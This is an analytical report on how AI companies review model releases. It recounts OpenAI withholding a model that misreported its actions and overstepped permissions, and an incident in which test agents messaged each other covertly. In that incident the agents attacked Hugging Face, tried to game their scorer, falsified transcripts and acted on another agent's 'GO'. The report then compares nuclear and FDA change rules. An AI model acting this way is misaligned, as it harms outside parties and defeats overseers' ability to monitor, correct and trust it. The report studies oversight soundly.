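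OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by thezvi that researchers had found the new model worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about which actions it had and hadn't taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

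The second problem resulted partly from an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the work is done. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A designer could sincerely regard some of this behaviour as progress, since a customer has little use for an agent that stops at every difficulty.

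OpenAI's designers and overseers seem to have agreed that GPT-6.1 Astra should not be released. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". On CNBC, Sam Altman treated this as a normal business decision, saying the company wasn't releasing the model because it would not have been good for users.

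Altman's description has some merit. A company with a working review process should sometimes reject a model without controversy, and after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. The decision fits that promise, although Jain's public explanation did not mention it. But "the bar" is vague, and to check whether OpenAI applied its usual standard, an outsider would need to know that standard and the model's scores.

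Circumstances also made this a fairly easy decision. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale. The day after the announcement, OpenAI launched a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and claimed that it came close to GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Najpotężniejsza AI okazała się zbyt nieprzewidywalna. OpenAI ma plan B*. OpenAI could also keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model and train it further. The company was also under unusual scrutiny, having paused some of its training days earlier after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

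Holding back a release mainly protects customers. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but sets "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation, so a strict standard for releases would not have stopped them.

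OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

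One of OpenAI's two complaints about GPT-6.1 was that it was less candid about its own work than GPT-6 Astra. The model OpenAI released was still less candid than Astra, though OpenAI may well have reduced the problem to a level it considered acceptable. An outsider could judge this by comparing the new model with GPT-6.1 on the same test. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests than Astra did, which makes its similar scores on the other alignment tests somewhat less reassuring.

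### Why some objections succeeded

Where reviewers prevailed, the designers no longer disagreed with them. Anthropic's staff had seen the same behaviour that Apollo reported, and OpenAI concluded from its own tests that GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough. At Google, and at OpenAI in 2025, the decision-makers thought the model was fit to launch, and they launched it. None of the four cases shows what happens when reviewers can stop a release and the designers remain unconvinced.

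Reviewers had a stronger case when they could compare the model with others. Apollo could report that the snapshot deceived more than any other model it had studied, and OpenAI could compare GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor. Anyone who wanted to release either model had to explain why it was worse than one that already existed. The GPT-4o testers could describe only a feeling. Bard's reviewers had better evidence, because they could point to concrete examples of dangerous advice. But Google had no earlier public chatbot to compare Bard with, and its leaders could answer that ChatGPT made mistakes too.

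How much a company stood to lose by waiting also affected its decision, though less than one might expect. Anthropic could fix the model and still release it, and OpenAI had other models to sell in October 2026. Google believed that it was falling behind a rival and had nothing else to offer. The pressure to avoid delay doesn't explain the GPT-4o update, because the older version was working well and OpenAI could have kept it for another month without losing much. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' objection because the objection was vague and no rule required anyone to take it seriously.

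Reviewers lost in the two earlier cases and got at least part of what they wanted in the two later ones, which could also be read as improvement. OpenAI did change its rules between its two decisions, but the Hugging Face attack or a summer of bad publicity could have made it more cautious without any new rule. Less than a month separated OpenAI's GPT-4o launch from the release of Claude Opus 4, so the difference between those two cases has more to do with the companies and the evidence than with time.

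### How the public came to hear of them

These four cases are a selected sample. Employees told reporters about Bard because they were unhappy with the decision. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users had seen the results. Apollo's advice became public because Anthropic chose to publish it, at a time when critics were faulting Google and OpenAI for releasing model cards late or not at all (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI discussed GPT-6.1 Astra with the Wall Street Journal the day before its annual developer conference, when many people were expecting a new model.

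Leaks probably make companies look worse than they are, because employees rarely contact reporters about reviews that went well. Voluntary disclosures probably have the opposite effect, since a company has more reason to publish advice it acted on than advice it ignored. Nobody knows whether these effects cancel out.

Public cases can be a misleading guide to how often a company overrules its reviewers. Suppose reviewers object to 100 releases and the company overrules them on 20. If the public hears about two of those 20 and two of the other 80, the company will appear to overrule its reviewers half the time, when it does so a fifth of the time. Different leaks could just as easily make it appear to overrule them less often than it does.

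The missing cases would also show how often reviewers are wrong. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. OpenAI had some excuse for discounting expert testers' unease in April 2025 if they had felt uneasy about all five updates and only one caused trouble, but it should have stopped the release if they had never complained before. OpenAI could check how often they had complained if it kept a record.

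## What happened at OpenAI in 2026?

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives because they thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, the employees sent their emails months before July, when agents under test broke out and attacked other companies. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time.

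The attack, two pauses in training and the dismissal of three safety researchers followed. The evidence is much better for some of these events than for others.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees warn executives about monitoring | Emails that reporters saw, and what unnamed employees told them |
| Late May to early July | Staff notice early signs of the agents' behaviour | OpenAI's own reports |
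| 8 to 13 July | Agents get in touch with each other and attack Hugging Face | Reports by OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators |
| August and September | OpenAI pauses some of its training twice | OpenAI's announcements |
| By 1 October | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | Both sides confirm the dismissals but dispute the reasons |
| 24 November | A news report describes alarm among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic | More than two dozen unnamed sources |

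### The warning

The reporters saw the employees' messages, so there is little doubt that someone raised the concern. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees, who were not authorised to speak publicly. DT Next reprinted the full report, in which employees also say that staff had asked for months about gaps in monitoring, and that the company dismissed their questions or acted too slowly. They say that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions. The report does not identify the executives who answered the emails.

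Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company took every security concern seriously, had internal channels for reporting safety issues, and acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers brought to it. He acknowledged "a need to move faster". In the remarks the paper reported, he neither confirmed nor denied the email exchange.

Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, said that his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who were all responsive. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. His complaint fits the employees' description of a company slow to act on warnings, although it concerned a product rather than the monitoring of tests.

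The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives answered the employees and turned them down, so its headline's claim that OpenAI "ignored" them is a little strong. The Times discloses in the report that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

There was a case for turning them down. OpenAI tests a model's hacking abilities partly to decide what protections it needs, so delaying the tests also delays that information. Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on its most advanced training runs and on models its own staff were using, because it considered these the riskiest. If the executives reasoned this way, they could have accepted everything the employees said about the tests and still disagreed about how much monitoring was enough. But the only reason in the report is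 the release date, which has no bearing on whether the tests were safe.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using such a board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team fixed the faults it found, and the tests resumed.

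According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits this well, since one team had the information and another made the decision. The staff on call in June had to make that decision under older rules. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

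On 8 July OpenAI started a new round of tests with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. Agents also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security tool.

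Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Three days later, following an alert, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, and it took responsibility on 21 July. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

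### What the agents were trying to do

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. On 26 August, METR published the results of an independent investigation and gave a different main motive. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

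METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. They therefore looked for ways to fool or tamper with the scorer, and went to Hugging Face for clues.

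The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not include that check, so the flags they already had would have passed, and the attack did not improve their scores. Many of the agents were also stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI's own account, published the same day, still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, though it also describes agents carrying on for days because they were worried about the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as METR's report, says that the motive agents most often gave in their written reasoning was to learn about the scorer, while others wanted solutions or login credentials. The two reports differ mainly in emphasis, but the difference affects the remedy.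 A developer can deal with agents that steal answers by keeping the answers out of reach, but if agents want to deceive whatever is marking them, the developer has to worry about every check they know of or imagine.

The investigators also found that the agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another, though all the examples METR saw were small. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But human overseers read the same transcripts, so a falsified one could mislead them even if the agent didn't intend it to.

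Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one that stopped because Hugging Face had nothing to do with its assignment, then continued when another agent posted "GO" on the board. It treated the message as authorisation, although the other agent had no power to authorise it. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI says it is now building training tasks to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

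### What the investigators were not asked

METR's report is the best public evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it cannot show whether the employees' complaint about monitoring was justified. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the company's safeguards had worked, how it had run its own investigation or what it planned to change.

The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to AI models for its experiments. It admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

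OpenAI's account is more relevant to the employees' warning. The company acknowledges that its monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running during these tests. It estimates that the system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This confirms a gap of the kind the employees had described. It doesn't prove that the attack would have failed if the executives had agreed with them, because OpenAI's estimate is for a newer system than the one it had when the employees wrote. Monitoring was also only part of the problem. In a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results in ways it had not intended, such as copying a program they were supposed to recreate. Better monitoring of the July tests would not have undone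 that training.

### Two pauses

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before resuming it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later said this "did not halt all research".

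In the post of 18 August, OpenAI said that before going further it wanted stronger isolation for work that ran untrusted code and tighter limits on internet access for risky work. It also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, it monitored every use with tools. OpenAI put the computing power needed for monitoring at about 20% of what the monitored models used, which helps explain why it had not monitored everything before. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment".

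An outsider with access could check most of the security conditions, such as whether monitors run on a test. The alignment condition is harder to check because OpenAI didn't specify how much evidence would be enough. After the attack, OpenAI put the burden of proof on its own designers, which the two employees had failed to achieve with their emails, but the company also decided whether the designers had met that burden.

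On 20 September, despite the new safeguards, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. They found ways to reach the live internet and to communicate with other agents they were not supposed to contact. OpenAI fixed the faults, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

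The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out harder routes, and the agents in July had been very persistent. Still, OpenAI had attacked its own defences and published some embarrassing results, which are much more useful to an overseer than an assurance that the systems are secure.

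On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Training had been running for three weeks when OpenAI gave its account of the restart on 23 October, and outsiders could not question the evidence until then.

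### Three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) confirms the date of the report. The three were Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation; Jasmine Wang, who had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases; and Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research who had tested models for misaligned behaviour.

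All three had pushed OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable. Before they answer, current models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitors partly depend on reading. The researchers had warned colleagues about possible new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control.

The Journal later described what led to the dismissals in an article that Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September, OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones because the company suspected them of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher. The security officers saw that some of the three had set their messages to that person to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.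 Korbak said the company told him that he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels".

On 8 October the researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day. Financial Express published their full statement.

| Point in dispute | The three researchers | OpenAI |
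|---|---|---|
| The rules | The company was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation | The policies were clear |
| What they did | They acted within their jobs and the norms of the time | They mishandled sensitive information |
| The explanation | They never received a written account of what they had mishandled | The breach of trust went beyond what the letter describes |
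| The motive | OpenAI punished them for speaking out or for working with outsiders | The dismissals were not about raising safety concerns |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni each give their own account in the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had tried to follow the policies at the time while staying in close contact with the outside investigators. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he discussed this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

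Wang's case was different. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny being the source of a story in The Information, a technology news site, about new designs that would be harder to monitor.

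According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers regard OpenAI's reasons for firing them as pretexts. The company firmly denies this and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and forgives mistakes made in good faith.

Part of this dispute is about facts, such as exactly what the researchers told outsiders. Even a complete record of their messages would not settle what the rules allowed, especially if written policy and daily practice no longer matched. It might also be unclear who could authorise an exception. Balesni says he understood that senior people supported his work, but an executive can support a project without approving everything someone shares while working on it.

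OpenAI has legitimate reasons to say little. It would normally keep personnel matters private, and a full explanation might reveal the information it was trying to protect. Anthropic also treats the design of its models as unusually sensitive. In October, it gave METR's staff access much like an employee's, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks.

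Nobody outside OpenAI can assess a breach that the company refuses to describe, and it could give the same reply whether or not it had good grounds. thezvi, a critic of OpenAI, writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of the company's record. A poor record justifies asking for more evidence, but it can't establish what these three people did.

### What the letter requests

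The researchers do not ask for their jobs back, or for the oversight bodies to review the dismissals. Most of their requests are about how OpenAI should work in future:

- OpenAI should keep its September promise to embed outside evaluators in the company, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to end or narrow that work.
- It should not go ahead with changes that make its models harder to monitor while it still relies on monitoring for safety.
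- It should publicly reaffirm that employees may raise concerns both inside and outside the company.
- It should set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.
- It should circulate the letter widely among its staff.

Clear rules on working with outsiders would do most to prevent another dispute like this. They would need to specify what information employees may share, through which channels and with whose approval. The rules would protect OpenAI as well as its staff, because an employee who broke them could hardly claim to have followed normal practice.

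OpenAI agreed with much of the letter. In a memo to staff that thezvi quotes, a research leader "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. In its public statement, OpenAI promised details of contracts with outside assessors within weeks, and accepted that keeping models monitorable needs a commitment from the whole industry, including itself. The statement did not announce any rules on how employees may work with outsiders.

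Until such rules exist, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to outsiders, even if OpenAI was right to make them. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell whether they are doing the same thing, so their safest course is to say less. That would make the next investigation after an incident harder.

### Alarm at two companies

In August, a source described "real concern internally" among researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). On 24 November, Axios published a much larger report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than those on sale, and that some had been difficult, or at times impossible, to control during tests.

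Daily Sabah summarises the report's two main concerns. One is that reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat for rewards and get around restrictions, as OpenAI had found in its own investigation. The other is that models increasingly conceal their reasoning, or write misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* quotes an unnamed researcher who expects that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

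Some sources thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. The sources also debated whether to keep future models for internal use. Some feared that their leaders would put profits before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the report includes no response from executives to that charge.

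A petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to slow AI development, gives a better idea of how common these views are than two dozen unnamed people can. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed it. Wang estimated that the signatories from all companies made up roughly 8 to 10% of the staff at leading AI developers. Someone can want a slower pace without wanting all training to stop, so support for a complete halt may be much smaller.

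An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's releases could take longer because of safety requirements it had recently introduced. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might delay or withhold a model even when waiting was expensive. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that Anthropic had also delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen its security.

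The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point, because OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible. Slower releases would not satisfy employees who think the danger begins in training. OpenAI had accepted in August that training could be a reason to stop. Its leaders and those employees still disagree about how much evidence is needed to start again, and the leaders make that decision.

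## When must a change or a surprise be reviewed again?

OpenAI's leaders decided when to stop training and when to restart it, and both times they were dealing with an incident that had just happened. A company or regulator can instead decide in advance which changes a designer may make alone and which need someone else's approval. American nuclear regulators wrote such a rule in 1962.

### The unreviewed safety question

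Before a reactor can operate, its owner writes a safety analysis report that describes the plant, the accidents that could happen there, and the calculations showing that the plant would withstand them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on this report when it grants a licence. Owners often replace parts and rewrite procedures, and it would be impractical for the NRC to approve every change, so its rule on changes, 10 CFR 50.59, lets owners make many of them without its prior approval.

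Originally, an owner had to ask whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that retired the term, describes the old test. A change needed approval if it might make an accident or equipment failure already covered in the plant's safety report more likely or worse, if it might create a new type of accident or failure, or if it reduced the safety margin behind one of the plant's operating limits.

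The term confused people because it sounds like doubt about whether the change is safe, when the owner only had to work out whether the NRC needed to check it. An owner could be certain a new valve was an improvement and still need permission to install it. Owners and regulators also read the test differently. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, asked the NRC's commissioners for permission to consult on guidance, partly because the industry's practice differed from what the agency's staff expected.

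The 1999 revision dropped the term and split the test into eight criteria, which were still in force in July 2026 according to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. In plain words, the owner must get a licence amendment before making a change that would:

1. make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent
2. make a failure of important safety equipment more than minimally likelier
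3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse
4. do the same for the consequences of an equipment failure
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the report
6. create the possibility that important equipment fails with a different result
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
8. depart from the methods of calculation that the report used to show the plant was safe.

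An owner needs approval if the answer to any of the questions is "yes", or if anything would change the operating limits written into the licence. The word "minimal" matters because the old test applied if a risk "may be increased", which, read literally, covered even a trivial increase.

The owner's own staff answer these questions. They must write down why the change needs no amendment, and the owner must send the NRC a summary at least every two years. For changes to the plant itself, the owner must also keep the full evaluation until the licence ends. The owner can still get an answer wrong, but an inspector can check its reasoning. OpenAI made a similar judgement when it decided that its test results for a near-final version of o1 still applied to the released version, but it had no fixed list of questions to answer for a regulator.

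The NRC also had to stop owners from avoiding the questions. The eighth criterion covers methods of calculation because an owner might otherwise adopt a more generous method, then use it to show that a later change to the plant was harmless. The NRC worried, too, that an owner could evaluate several changes together and let an improvement in one hide a problem in another. Owners must also consider changes to parts that the report omits. If the report describes a pump but not its bearings, an owner who changes the bearings must still ask whether the pump will work as described.

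Plant owners have to go through the questions even for a safety improvement that the NRC has ordered. The NRC gives the example of an owner who connects a new diesel generator to prepare for a power failure. If the connection makes the plant's existing electrical equipment more likely to fail, the NRC needs to review the change. AI developers could apply the same principle when they retrain a model to remove a fault, since the retraining may change something else.

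In July 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen the rule. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that owners could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. They could also change some calculation methods without asking, if the NRC had approved their programme for checking them. The NRC would then review how an owner checks its methods rather than each method. The NRC took comments until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Power Magazine in July that the commissioners should get a final version to review around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

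### When nobody proposed a change

The eight questions work best when someone wants to do something new and can be asked about it first. But sometimes an engineer discovers that a running plant has never matched its safety report, or that the report missed a danger, and by then it is too late to get approval in advance.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) deals with this directly in a separate rule for its own nuclear sites, which contractors run. DOE still uses the old term, and its *Unreviewed Safety Question (USQ)* defines it much as the NRC used to, but adds a fourth condition, that the safety analysis itself may be inadequate. A contractor can therefore have an unreviewed safety question without having changed anything.

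FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process* reproduces the rule, 10 CFR 830.203, as it stood in January 2025. A contractor that learns of a possible gap in the analysis must put or keep the facility in a safe condition and notify DOE. It then decides, under a procedure that DOE has approved, whether the gap is an unreviewed safety question, and promptly reports the answer. It must send DOE an evaluation of the situation before lifting any restrictions it has imposed. It also needs DOE's approval before taking any action that involves an unreviewed safety question.

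The presumption is different at commercial reactors. The NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a guide for its inspectors, leaves it to a senior reactor operator on shift, who works for the owner, to decide whether there is "reasonable assurance" that a piece of equipment can still do its safety job. Once the operator declares it operable, it is presumed to remain so until evidence points to a substantive problem. A question or concern alone doesn't remove the presumption, even if it comes from an inspector.

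Suppose an emergency generator's bearing runs hot during a test and the operator judges that the generator would still work. An inspector can't overturn that judgement just because they feel uneasy. But if the inspector finds that the temperature has been rising for months, or that the bearing is running hotter than the manufacturer's manual allows, the owner has to address the evidence. The guide also doesn't allow "don't know" as an answer, so the operator must promptly decide whether the generator is operable or inoperable with the information available.

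If the plant turns out to be in an unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety, the owner must tell the NRC as soon as practical and within eight hours, according to the eCFR. The owner must also resolve any mismatch between the plant and its safety report, either by restoring the plant to match the report or by proposing a change to the report. If changing the report needs the NRC's approval under the eight criteria, the owner can't close the matter until the NRC approves the change.

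The NRC has a better case for the presumption than NASA and Thiokol had before Challenger, when they mistakenly made engineers show that the shuttle wasn't ready. Plant owners keep testing safety equipment against a written standard, and a plant that stopped for every question would hardly run. Years of successful tests are good evidence that a generator works, but they would be much weaker evidence if its maker rebuilt it every month, which is closer to the situation of a company that buys an AI agent.

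### Approving the changes in advance

Medical device makers in the United States normally need a new submission to the FDA when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for developers of AI devices, who may want to retrain a device each time they collect more data. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The developer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

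A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the developer intends to make. The second sets out how the developer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release it, including the scores the software must reach to pass. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the developer can test, so a plan to "improve the model as needed" would not meet this recommendation.

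Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its developer expects hospitals to buy new scanners, so it plans to retrain the program on images from them. The plan might require the new version to find at least 95% of strokes in a set of scans kept out of training, and to do no worse than the old version on scans from older machines. The developer can release the new version if it meets both requirements; otherwise, hospitals keep the old one. The plan would not cover a version that also looks for tumours, because that would change what the device is for.

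A nuclear plant owner may propose any change and then assess what effects it could have. The device developer has permission only for the changes it listed, but it has that permission before it knows exactly how the retrained program will behave. The FDA has in effect approved a test for the retrained program rather than the program itself. That makes sense if the test measures what could go wrong, but much less sense if retraining can cause harm the test doesn't measure.

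### What Europe and OpenAI count as a change

The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the duties for these systems apply, a provider will need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance won't count.

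For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so a new assessment does not necessarily involve a new reviewer. Under the Act, anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A hospital that retrains a system it bought could therefore take on the designer's legal duties as well as the practical ones.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are covered by different provisions. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for developers of the most powerful models. Developers who sign it agree to update their safety report on a model when they have reason to believe their justification for accepting its risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools or a serious incident could give them such a reason. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish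 updating the report before releasing the changed model.

This duty covers surprises as well as planned changes, as DOE's does. But it depends on the developer noticing that its justification has weakened, and the developer has more to lose from noticing than anyone else. So for its most capable models, the developer must also update the report at least every six months in most cases, even if it has noticed nothing.

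Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, new frontier models go through the full review process, while a smaller update does so only if it brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. OpenAI relies on automated tests to keep up with frequent updates and can follow those tests with slower expert studies. It also reopens its earlier findings if it changes how it offers a model, such as by letting customers fine-tune it, so significantly that the existing report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies.

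This saves expert reviewers from repeating months of work for every adjustment. But the full review begins only after someone notices an unexpected increase in capability, so the process relies heavily on the automated tests. The framework also covers only severe risks. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model too flattering but no better at building weapons, so a test for increased capability would have given no reason to stop it.

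### A customer-service agent that starts giving refunds

To compare how these rules would treat the same change, suppose an online shop buys a customer-service agent from a developer. In February the shop's reviewers approve it after 2,000 test conversations, in which it answers questions about orders and passes every refund request to a member of staff. The agent can log in to the payment system to look up what a customer paid. The same login also lets it issue refunds, but nobody tests this because the agent never tries to issue one.

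In April the developer retrains the agent on recent conversations and rewards it for settling complaints without handing them over. The new version starts issuing refunds itself. In its first week it pays 300 of them, averaging £22.

The shop and the developer have a change plan that allows retraining if the agent still answers at least 95% of the original 2,000 test questions correctly and has no new tools. The April version scores 97% and uses the same login as before. It meets every condition, so the developer can release it under the plan without asking the shop.

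Under the nuclear questions, the answer depends on which effects the developer's staff consider. If they consider only the intended effects, they will probably conclude that the agent will make the same kinds of mistake as before, slightly less often. But if someone notices that the login can issue refunds, the fifth question applies and the developer would need approval. Until April, the worst the agent could do was mislead a customer. Now it can pay out the shop's money by mistake, which is a different type of accident.

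| | Nuclear-style questions | The change plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of refunds before release | The developer probably goes ahead | The developer goes ahead |
| Someone notices what the login can do | The developer needs approval | The developer can still go ahead |
| Refunds appear in use | Under DOE's version, block them and tell the shop until someone has evaluated them | The plan has no answer, unless it includes monitoring |

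A better plan would also let the developer go ahead, but only after testing the refunds. Suppose that in February both sides had expected the agent to handle refunds one day. They might have agreed to let it pay up to £25 once it had judged 1,000 old disputes and wrongly paid fewer than 1% of them. The developer could then run that test in April and, if the agent passed, release the new version without waiting for further approval, because the reviewers had already done their work. Under the nuclear questions, the first automatic refund would still need the shop's approval, because nobody had analysed that type of mistake before.

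In the actual case, the developer may argue that the refunds help the shop. If 4% of the 300 are undeserved, the shop loses £264 a week, but if each refund saves six minutes of a £15-an-hour employee's time, it gains £450. The developer could be right and still have needed permission. The NRC dropped the word "safety" from the name of its test to make that distinction clear. The shop might also care about things these figures leave out, such as customers learning which complaints get them money.

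None of the public rules would help the shop much. A shop's customer-service agent isn't one of the EU's listed high-risk uses, so the rules on substantial modification wouldn't apply. Refunds of £22 are also far less serious than the severe risks in OpenAI's framework. For ordinary agents like this one, the shop's protection would come mainly from its contract with the developer.

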